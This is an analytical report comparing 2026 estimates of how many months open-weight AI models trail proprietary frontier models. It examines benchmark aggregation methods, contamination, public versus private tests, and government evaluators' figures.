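The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills.

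Uneven skills affect a lag in days because they can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose an open-weight model has an ability of 150 in coding and 130 in science, and a proprietary model has 138 and 146. If both skills count equally, the proprietary model leads by 142 to 140. If coding counts for three quarters of the total, the open-weight model leads by 145 to 140 and has already caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro is similarly stronger in software than in science. When version 5 launched, Kimi had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so its lag on that test was zero.

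Anyone who dislikes the Intelligence Index's mix of benchmarks can look up the weights and change them. In item response theory, the weights mostly result from the fit. A steep benchmark near a model's own level influences its estimated ability more than a shallow one, and five coding benchmarks influence it more than one science benchmark. The blogger datamager, who applied the method to Artificial Analysis's published results, proposed that no single test should carry more than 40 per cent of the measurement. datamager also wanted at least three tests harder than the frontier, but found only two. With few hard tests, there is little evidence for ranking the best models, and that ranking determines the lag of a leading open-weight model.

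Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can also distort the scale. In the invented case with three benchmarks, suppose the older model had seen some of the middle benchmark's questions and scored 50 per cent on it instead of 27. The fit would lower that benchmark's difficulty from 150 to 140, and the newer model's ability from 160 to 150. The newer model would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 20 points to 10.

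Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the same pattern in real data. The study estimates how fast the price of AI of a given quality has fallen, measuring quality on a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Its main estimate is a fall of 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40 per cent. Zhu then removed six of the scale's anchor benchmarks because they were possibly contaminated. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the estimated rate of price decline dropped by 0.40 to 0.51 under two ways of handling measurement error, a change about as large as the main estimate. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments".

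A price index requires the size of the differences between models, because it measures how much better this year's models are than last year's. Judging whether a gap of 31 points is large or small requires the same information. Calculating a lag in days requires only the ranking, so Zhu's result is mostly favorable to Raschka's method.

Still, a correlation of 0.998 is compatible with a typical shift of almost two places in a list of 100 models. Most such shifts would not affect a lag, but if an open-weight model changed places with the proprietary model it had just matched, its lag could change by months.

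## Other studies that combine many benchmarks

Several groups have measured the same gap by combining many benchmarks. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to six months, all longer than the 93 days Raschka counted. The groups don't necessarily disagree with him about how good the models are, because their methods differ from his in what they average, how they treat small differences in score and which tests they use.

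### Averaging over days and allowing for error

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is the average of 148 daily lags, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Each lag runs from the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model.

The researchers tested whether one model was significantly better than another by drawing random samples from the benchmark scores and refitting the index to each one. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples, even if it lost in the rest.

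This threshold shortens the average lag, which would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model's own score had to be higher. Raschka required a score at least as high, so the six-month figure is closer to his method. The average gap in scores also fits six months better. It was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and the frontier on this index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

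The threshold also favours models with few test results. Their estimated ability varies more from sample to sample, so they are more likely to come out ahead in at least 5 per cent of samples.

Six months is still about twice 93 days. Part of the difference is timing, since Raschka measured the lag 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, when it was still fairly low. His rule would have given an average lag of up to 145 days, or 4.8 months, over the 100 days between the two Kimi releases. The rest may come from the different index, or from real progress by open-weight developers between spring and December.

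There is some evidence that open-weight models have gained on the frontier on Epoch AI's own index. On 1 September the gap was 5 points, according to Mozilla, down from the average of 8 earlier in the year. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of a little over four months. But the frontier may have been moving faster by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, almost 7 points above Epoch AI's earlier score for GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 131 days before it. At that pace, 5 points is a lag of only a little over three months.

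Epoch AI made an earlier estimate in October 2025, covering the period since January 2023. It found that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and by an average of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch averaged over score levels this time, instead of days. For each level that both kinds of model had reached, it measured the time from the first proprietary model to the first open-weight one. Levels that no open-weight model had yet reached were left out, which tends to make the average lag too short.

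Epoch AI described the four-month gap it found in 2026 as slightly longer than the earlier result. The two figures are weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the averaging rule had changed.

An average over almost three years also hides very different cases. DeepSeek-V2 needed about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was on par with the leading proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. On Epoch AI's scale, it scored about 2 points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero because that difference was too small to be significant. A rule requiring the full score would have produced a lag.

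By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had measured the lag in two narrower abilities but had not published a newer overall figure. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both lags are longer than the overall average from the spring.

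### A straight line to zero

In June, Dborin, the founder of the company Doubleword, forecast that the gap would fall to zero by 3 December 2026. The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and he extended that trend in a straight line. On 3 December, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days.

The rest of Dborin's post undermines the prediction in its title. Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag stayed at just under five months throughout. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most of the other measures.

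An average can hide a large fall in one lag if many others rise slightly. If the coding lag fell by 13.5 months and the other 17 lags each grew by a little over three weeks, the average of the 18 would not change.

The lag on the Intelligence Index may have shrunk partly because the lag on a combined index is not the average of the lags on its parts. Skills in which the frontier is improving faster count for more. Suppose the frontier steadily gains 4 points a month in coding and 1 point a month in science, and open-weight models are one month behind in coding and nine months behind in science. On an index that weights the two equally, open-weight models would be 2.6 months behind, although the average of the two lags is five months.

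| | Frontier's gain per month | Lag | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 1 month | 4 |
| Science | 1 | 9 months | 9 |
| Both added together | 5 | 2.6 months | 13 |

The two lags average five months, but on the combined score open-weight models are 13 points behind a frontier that gains 5 points a month, so they trail by 2.6 months. Coding is probably the skill that has improved fastest. If so, catching up in coding would have shortened the lag on the index much more than it would have shortened the average of the 18 lags.

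The straight line also required open-weight models to improve much faster than the frontier. On 17 June, yaroslavvb found the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released on 5 March. To reach zero by 3 December, open-weight models had to cover the 273 days of frontier progress since 5 March in 169 days. By Raschka's count, they had reached the frontier's 1 September level by then, so they covered 180 days of progress. That is slightly faster than the frontier moved, but much slower than the line implied. The comparison is rough because the June and December positions come from different indices.

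Extending a straight line through past lags assumes that open-weight developers will keep gaining at the same rate. Much of their past gain came in coding, where by June they were only a month or two behind, so further gains had to come mostly from skills in which the lag had been growing. The flat average, just under five months, was the better guide, although it was almost two months longer than the lag on 3 December.

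### When open-weight models improve faster

The non-profit METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software engineering task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data for the September 2026 edition of its report and put the lag at about 4.4 months. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so it also gave the time each group takes to double its horizon, 5.5 months for proprietary models and 3.9 for open-weight ones. In the time proprietary models need for one doubling, 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. That gives the ratio between the two horizons:

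2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

At any one time, proprietary models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

If the two groups have different doubling times, the lag can't stay at 4.4 months. In one month, open-weight models make a gain that takes proprietary models 5.5 / 3.9 = 1.41 months, so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months every month. Starting from a 12-hour frontier and a lag of 4.4 months, the two trends would continue like this.

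| Months from the start | Proprietary horizon | Open-weight horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 hours | 6.9 hours | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 17.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 6 | 25.6 hours | 20.0 hours | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 37.3 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.7 months |

The lag reaches zero after 10.7 months. Open-weight models also reach today's frontier in less time than the lag, because they make up 0.8 of a doubling in 3.1 months at their own faster rate. Mozilla's summary that open-weight models get there four months later is too simple, because its own doubling times imply that the lag is shrinking.

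If the lag was 4.4 months on 1 September, these trends imply it was about 96 days on 3 December. The close match with Raschka's 93 days is probably luck, because the 96 comes from smooth curves for software tasks and his figure comes from a single day on a general index.

The same trends would bring the lag to zero in late July 2027, but this is another straight-line forecast and deserves as much suspicion as the first. The trends can be partly tested by extending them backwards, which puts open-weight models about ten months behind in July 2025. In METR's preliminary tests of Chinese models, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of perhaps six to nine months. So the gap has probably been closing more slowly than the doubling times suggest, if it has been closing at all.

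There are other reasons for caution. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. METR doesn't test every model and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely, so a trend for open-weight models can depend on a few models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

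Mozilla also has a stake in the answer. Its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The 4.4-month lag does not look especially favourable to open-weight models, though, since it is slightly longer than Epoch AI's headline figure. Mozilla announced a more flattering figure with the July edition, saying the performance gap had narrowed to 3 per cent. That figure is a difference in scores, so it can't be compared with a lag in months.

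### New tests for each era

The other estimates place models from different years on one scale or fit one trend through them. SemiAnalysis considers it a mistake to use a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Its August 2026 analysis therefore uses different tests for each of three eras.

For the first era, from 2022 to 2024, SemiAnalysis used short tasks such as school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming problems. For the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, it used competition mathematics and expert-level exam questions. The current era is about agents, so the tests cover software engineering, web research and office work. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, and ran the older open-weight models on the software and hardware in use when those models were released.

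On each test, the best result of the era counts as 100. A score of 27 on a hard test where the best is 30 becomes 90, as does a score of 81 on an easier test where the best is 90. Without this step, a test on which every model scores low would hardly affect the average.

Because scores from different eras don't form a continuous series, SemiAnalysis timed how long open-weight developers took to match the first proprietary model of each era. The first interval below starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

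| Era | Proprietary model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | Almost 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The firm concluded that the gap moves in cycles. A frontier company jumps ahead with a research advance, then others work out what it did and catch up, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Each cycle has been shorter than the one before. The gap between the first proprietary model and its first serious open-weight rival was about 36 points in the first era and 12 in the second.

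SemiAnalysis says the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era. That fits Claude Opus 4.5 well, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own tests, and matching it took about 70 per cent as long as matching o1. With only three eras, whether the catch-up time appears to halve or to fall more slowly depends on which of those two models is used.

More frequent releases may explain some of the speed-up. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second, and every 51 days in the agentic era. More frequent releases tend to contain smaller improvements, which take less time to match.

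A short catch-up time also doesn't mean the gap to the frontier has closed. By the time DeepSeek matched o1 in May 2025, OpenAI had released o3. Epoch AI's average differs mainly in that it always compares the best open-weight model with the whole history of the frontier.

The choice of tests can change the measured gap considerably. For DeepSeek-R1, Raschka counts 130 days, from the release of o1-preview to that of the original R1 in January 2025. SemiAnalysis counts from the same day but finds the original R1 still 12 points short, so its gap ends with the improved version released in May. Its tests for that era concentrate on mathematics and hard questions, the areas where o1 was strongest. For recent models, SemiAnalysis finds the smaller gap. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on its agentic tests, but on the Progress Index it had only matched a proprietary model from April. SemiAnalysis's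 own staff still preferred Fable 5 for everyday work.

RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) also found that catch-up times on individual benchmarks were shorter for newer models. Open-weight developers took 13 to 18 months to match GPT-4 on three older tests, but at most seven months to match GPT-4o. They matched Claude Opus 4.6 in three months on one newer test and in one month on another. These last two figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only a little over three months before the analysis came out, too recently for it to record a longer catch-up time.

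### The estimates compared

| Study | Measure | Averaging rule | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average over score levels that both groups had reached | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average over days, ignoring differences that are not significant | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
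| Epoch AI, stricter rule | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average over days, requiring a higher score | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Dborin, trend | Intelligence Index | Straight line through past lags | Summer 2024 to June 2026 | Zero by 3 December 2026 |
| Dborin, average | 18 separate measures | Average of the 18 lags, month by month | To June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla | METR time horizons | Fitted exponential trends | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
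| SemiAnalysis | Different tests for each era | Time to match the era's first proprietary model | 2023 to August 2026 | Almost 17 months, then 8.5, then 4.8 to 6 |
| Raschka | Progress Index | None, a single date | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

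## Public tests and private tests

Most estimates of the gap mix public tests, whose questions anyone can download, with private tests, whose owners withhold the questions or answers. *How far behind are open models?* separates the two. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to six months on public tests, close to Epoch AI's overall average for the same spring, and by roughly eight to ten months on private tests.

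The study comes from the team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher, runs the benchmark. Backlist, a site that ranks posts, featured his summary of the study on 28 May 2026, so the results predate Kimi K3.

Ihle's team used eight private and nine public benchmarks. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The groups have no benchmarks in common, so the team takes their agreement as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. The analysis has about 110 data points, or six or seven per benchmark, so the curves for any one period depend on a few releases.

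### Starting and stopping the clock

The team measured each gap as follows.

1. Set thresholds on a benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points.
2. Start a clock when the first proprietary model crosses a threshold.
3. Stop it when the first open-weight model crosses the same threshold.
4. Record the time between the two under the release date of the open-weight model.

If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts the pair once for that benchmark. For example, on several benchmarks DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to cross thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first. Each of those benchmarks contributes one gap of 4.3 months.

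Raschka's lag for DeepSeek-R1 is the same. The two methods give different results when an open-weight model closes several gaps at once. Suppose the Progress Index has thresholds at 323 and 337, and no open-weight model had reached either before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Threshold | First proprietary model | First open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 148 days |
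| 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 64 days |

The threshold method would count both gaps, which average 106 days. Raschka counts only the 64 days for the higher score, so his figure measures how far behind Kimi was when its weights came out, rather than how long the gaps it closed had lasted on average.

A reader of the study asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, when its score suggested a shorter lag. The team replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but that it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months.

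The threshold method can therefore produce longer gaps than Raschka's method for the same models. But the team used it for both public and private tests, so it can't explain why the private tests show a longer gap.

### Contamination and practice

Ihle's team thinks the difference arises because open-weight developers fail to remove all benchmark questions from their training data (contamination), train their models towards known tests, or both. A developer can train a model towards a test without using any of its questions, by generating thousands of similar problems for the model to practise on. The model gets better at such problems, but its score rises more than its ability at other work.

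Keeping test questions private prevents models from being trained on those questions, but only partly prevents training on similar tasks, because developers often know what kind of task a private test contains. The team expects some training towards private tests too, and therefore suspects that the gap is even larger on real work than on private tests.

Proprietary developers can also train on public questions, so contamination narrows the gap only if open-weight models benefit from it more. That might happen without any misconduct. An open-weight model that reaches a score five months after a proprietary one has usually been trained on more recent data, which includes five more months of people posting and discussing the questions.

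Lambert holds a moderate version of this view. In Interconnects AI, he presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls their models strong and considers it naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone. He says open-weight models are very far behind on some tests, for example WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, both among the study's eight private benchmarks.

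### Other reasons for a longer private gap

The team raises several problems with its own data, and most of them would make the private gap look too long.

How an open-weight model is hosted can affect its score on a private test. People who run such a test may not want to send its questions to a Chinese developer, so they rent the model from another company that promises not to keep the data. WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, all do this. A small error in how that company runs the model can lower its scores without anyone noticing. Testers can compare several hosts, but the team says subtle faults are hard to rule out. Testers have less reason to avoid the developer's own service when the test is public.

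Luck also matters, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true level. A model whose true level is 48 per cent, measured with a standard error of 2 points, has a 16 per cent chance of crossing a threshold of 50 per cent. If five such proprietary models are tested, the chance that at least one crosses is 58 per cent. Benchmarks usually include more proprietary models than open-weight ones, so the lag tends to be measured from too early a date.

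Missing models can make the measured gap too long or too short. If nobody tests an open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold in January, and the next one crosses it in April, the gap comes out three months too long. A missing proprietary model can make it too short. This problem is more likely with private tests because outsiders can't fill in the missing scores.

The team rejected a threshold when a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The team overruled some of them, always to accept a data point that Opus had rejected, so the selection leans towards including marginal cases, where a missing model is most likely to matter. The team published its code, data and reasons, so other researchers can redo the selection.

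Some of the private tests were not fully private either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test models on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation sends the questions through companies' paid interfaces, so proprietary developers receive them directly, while the questions for open-weight models go to outside hosts. If either kind of access raised proprietary scores, the study would have measured the lag from too early a date, making it look longer. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each count as two benchmarks in the study, so four of the eight private tests have this problem.

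The main weakness of the public-test data is its reliance on scores that developers reported themselves. About 70 per cent of the GSM8K scores came from developers' technical reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight model that was first to cross a threshold did so on a score the team had added by hand from public or self-reported sources. If those scores were inflated, the gap measured on public tests is too short.

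Of the six benchmarks with the cleanest data, three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Even a comparison of these six would not separate the effect of privacy from the effect of subject, because the public ones are science and mathematics exams, while two of the private ones are about programming. The full study has the same problem. Its reasoning category had a clearly larger gap than the others, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

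Estimates from private tests also vary. Mozilla used METR's time horizons, which the study counts as private, and found a lag of 4.4 months, about half the study's gap on private tests. Part of that difference may come from method, since Mozilla fitted trends instead of timing individual thresholds.

Because so many of these problems lengthen the measured private gap, the true ratio of the private gap to the public gap is probably below two. But hosting faults and luck are unlikely to explain the whole difference, given its size and Lambert's two examples.

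### From 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis has increased the share of private, held-out material in its Intelligence Index out of the same concern. On 4 September it raised the share from 20 to 40 per cent to make the tests harder for developers to game. The share rose to 45 per cent in version 4.3 and to 60 per cent in version 5, launched on 27 October.

Just before the last change, Willison reported scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On version 5, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 the same 58 but Kimi only 46. The gap grew from 3 points to 12 in four days, although neither model had changed.

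Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The best models with public weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 had scored at least 42 on version 4.3, so the version change lowered its score by at least ten points. The 26-point gap lasted only eight days, until Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

Version 5 also added harder tests and more multi-step tasks, so the jump from 3 to 12 may not be due entirely to public tests having overstated Kimi's ability. The scores on individual tests help separate these effects.

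Artificial Analysis marked which tests in version 4.3 were private. The private tests kept in version 5, together with the new coding test FrontierCode 2.0, make up exactly 60 per cent of that version. In FrontierCode, made by the AI coding company Cognition, a model passes a task only if its change to a project is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. Kimi scored 25.5 per cent on it, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

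The table combines these figures with the launch scores and with leaderboard results that Amazon reproduced on 1 December. The last column multiplies each difference by the test's weight to show how much of the 12-point gap comes from that test.

| Test | Private? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
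| HLE-Diamond | No | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 67% | 65% | −0.2 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 1,672 Elo | 1,797 Elo | 0.9 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 73% | 70% | −0.2 points |

These seven tests account for the whole gap, to within a point of rounding error. The other two, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, must therefore have added little together.

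The three public tests have only 35 per cent of the weight but contribute 6.7 points, more than half of the gap. The four private tests have 45 per cent of the weight and contribute 5.4 points. Kimi's two largest deficits are on public tests. It trailed by 31 points on one of them, HLE-Diamond, although developers had plenty of time to train on its questions. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of an exam that was already in the index in early 2025.

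Privacy may explain some of the increase in the gap, as opposed to the gap itself. The additional 15 per cent of weight on private tests comes from FrontierCode, which contributes 3.1 points to the gap. If the public tests it replaced had shown no difference between the two models, FrontierCode would account for about a third of the nine-point increase. The other new test, Terminal-Bench-Science, is public and has the same weight, and it widened the gap slightly more than FrontierCode did.

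Privacy alone does not explain the FrontierCode result either. Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 per cent, almost the same as Kimi, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 28 per cent. These results would be odd if the test's privacy were the main reason for Kimi's low score.

### Harder tests spread the models out

All 13 models in Amazon's comparison scored between 78.7 and 90.8 on an older version of GDPval-AA, one of the tests that version 5 dropped. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored lowest, at 78.7, but it solved nothing on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An index that contains tests like GDPval-AA will show a small gap even if no model has been trained on the questions.

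Amazon's comparison also lets readers check public tests against private ones within a single skill, because it includes public software tests and tasks from Amazon's own businesses that the company keeps out of training. The scores below are percentages or similar marks out of 100. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026.

| Software test | Questions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
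|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench | Public | 24.1 | 68.8 | 54.8 | 10.1 |
| AI SWE | Held out by Amazon | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Held out by Amazon | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

Results from other public tests weaken the case for contamination, which would be strong based on DeepSWE and AI SWE alone. Kimi beats Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE, which is public, and loses by almost 27 on AI SWE, which is held out. But it loses by even more on FrontierSWE v2 and ProgramBench, which are also public. DeepSWE is unusual because it hardly separates the models, with GPT-5.5 only 2 points behind Opus 5.5.

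Difficulty does not explain everything, though. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is hard enough that GPT-5.5 scores only 13, yet Kimi, which led the test in October, is still level with the best proprietary models. Moonshot may have trained Kimi towards this well-known test, or the model may be very good at working on a command line.

Amazon has an interest in the results. Its model, Ergo, beats Kimi on both held-out tests but loses to it on three of the four public ones. Amazon presents the held-out tasks as the more objective measure. Even if those tasks were not in Ergo's training data, its developers may know far better than Moonshot what work at Amazon looks like. FrontierMath has the same problem, since a private test can still be partly familiar to one of the developers being compared.

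### Private tests on which Kimi does well

Kimi's results on private tests of office work don't fit the study's pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had an Elo rating of 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are entirely private. Only Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 1,574, and K3 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 48 days before K3's weights, so K3's lag at release on this test was about half the 95 days Raschka found on the Progress Index. On AutomationBench-AA, also private, Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

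Open-weight models look worse in results from real users. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform in tasks that people bring themselves, so there are no fixed questions to train on. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the ranking but only 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. It was fourth on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the nine-place difference is only a rough indication, but it supports the team's suspicion that open-weight models are further behind in everyday use than on benchmarks.

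### What this does to a count in days

A fourfold increase in the point gap does not mean the lag in time has grown fourfold, because new tests are often ones on which proprietary models have just improved very quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's score in Amazon's comparison rose from 6.3 with GPT-5.5 in April to 67.9 with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Kimi is 32 points behind Astra, which is a little over two months of progress at OpenAI's average pace over that period.

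The change of version altered the order of the models, and the lag in days depends on that order. On version 4.3, Kimi was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and only Opus 5.5 had a higher score. Opus 5.5 came out after 4 September, when Fable 5.1 still led the index, so Kimi's lag at release would have been under 61 days. On version 5, Astra is 11 points ahead of Kimi. Artificial Analysis had already tested Astra by 3 September, so the lag becomes at least 62 days, and longer if an earlier proprietary model also scores 46 or more.

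Results on Amazon's held-out software tasks are consistent with a longer lag. On AI SWE, Kimi scores above GPT-5.5 and below GPT-6 Astra. If no proprietary model released before GPT-5.5 had reached Kimi's score, the first to do so came out between late April and early September, so Kimi's lag at release on those tasks was between two and six and a half months.

Raschka's 64 days at release is at the bottom of that range. His 93 days on 3 December therefore probably understates how far Kimi trails on work that its developers could not prepare it for. Doubling the figure would be too large a correction, though the ratio in the 17-benchmark study might suggest it. That ratio comes from older models and from data that tend to exaggerate the private gap, and on version 5 the public tests hurt Kimi more than the private ones did. The right correction also depends on the mix of tests behind the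 Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis has not published. If private tests influence the index as much as they do version 5, the 93 days may already include much of the correction.

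## What government evaluators measured

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and both have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Their published estimates for 2026 range from four to about eight months, all longer than Raschka's 93 days.

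### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The longest estimated lag is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas. Its scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the two accounts part ways.

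| Area | Benchmarks | Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (non-public questions) | 17 points |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 14 points |
| Software engineering | PortBench (non-public), SWE-bench Verified | 10.5 points |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond | −0.5 points |
| Mathematics | Three sets of competition problems | −2.7 points |

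V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, so its whole deficit comes from the other three areas. CAISI gives each area equal weight, so the single benchmarks used for abstract reasoning and cybersecurity each counted for a fifth of the result. On a plain average of the five areas, V4 Pro trailed by 7.7 points. Without those two areas, it would have trailed by 2.4 points.

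### From points to months

CAISI combines the results with a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI's, giving each task its own difficulty and assuming the same slope for all of them. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

Ratio of odds = 10^(difference in score / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead means 14 times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. Opus 4.6, which scored 999, should solve 76 per cent of them.

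To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with a similar score, in this case GPT-5. It also fits one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead. A fitted line smooths out the steps that Raschka's rule follows, so a single surprising release changes the lag less.

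If GPT-5 also scores about 800, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5 came out, or 54 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Random variation in which tasks were sampled therefore can't explain why CAISI found a lag of eight months when Epoch AI's average for the same spring was four.

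CAISI's lines compare models by country, not by whether their weights are open. The distinction made little difference in the spring, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but an American open-weight model such as Amazon Ergo would be grouped with the leading country's models.

### The dispute over the eight months

Kimi K3 prompted the loudest objections. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its July release with official and other estimates that China lagged by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and guessed six. But K3 came out almost three months after V4 Pro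 and from a different company, so its strength shows only that the eight-month estimate soon went out of date, not that CAISI misjudged V4 Pro.

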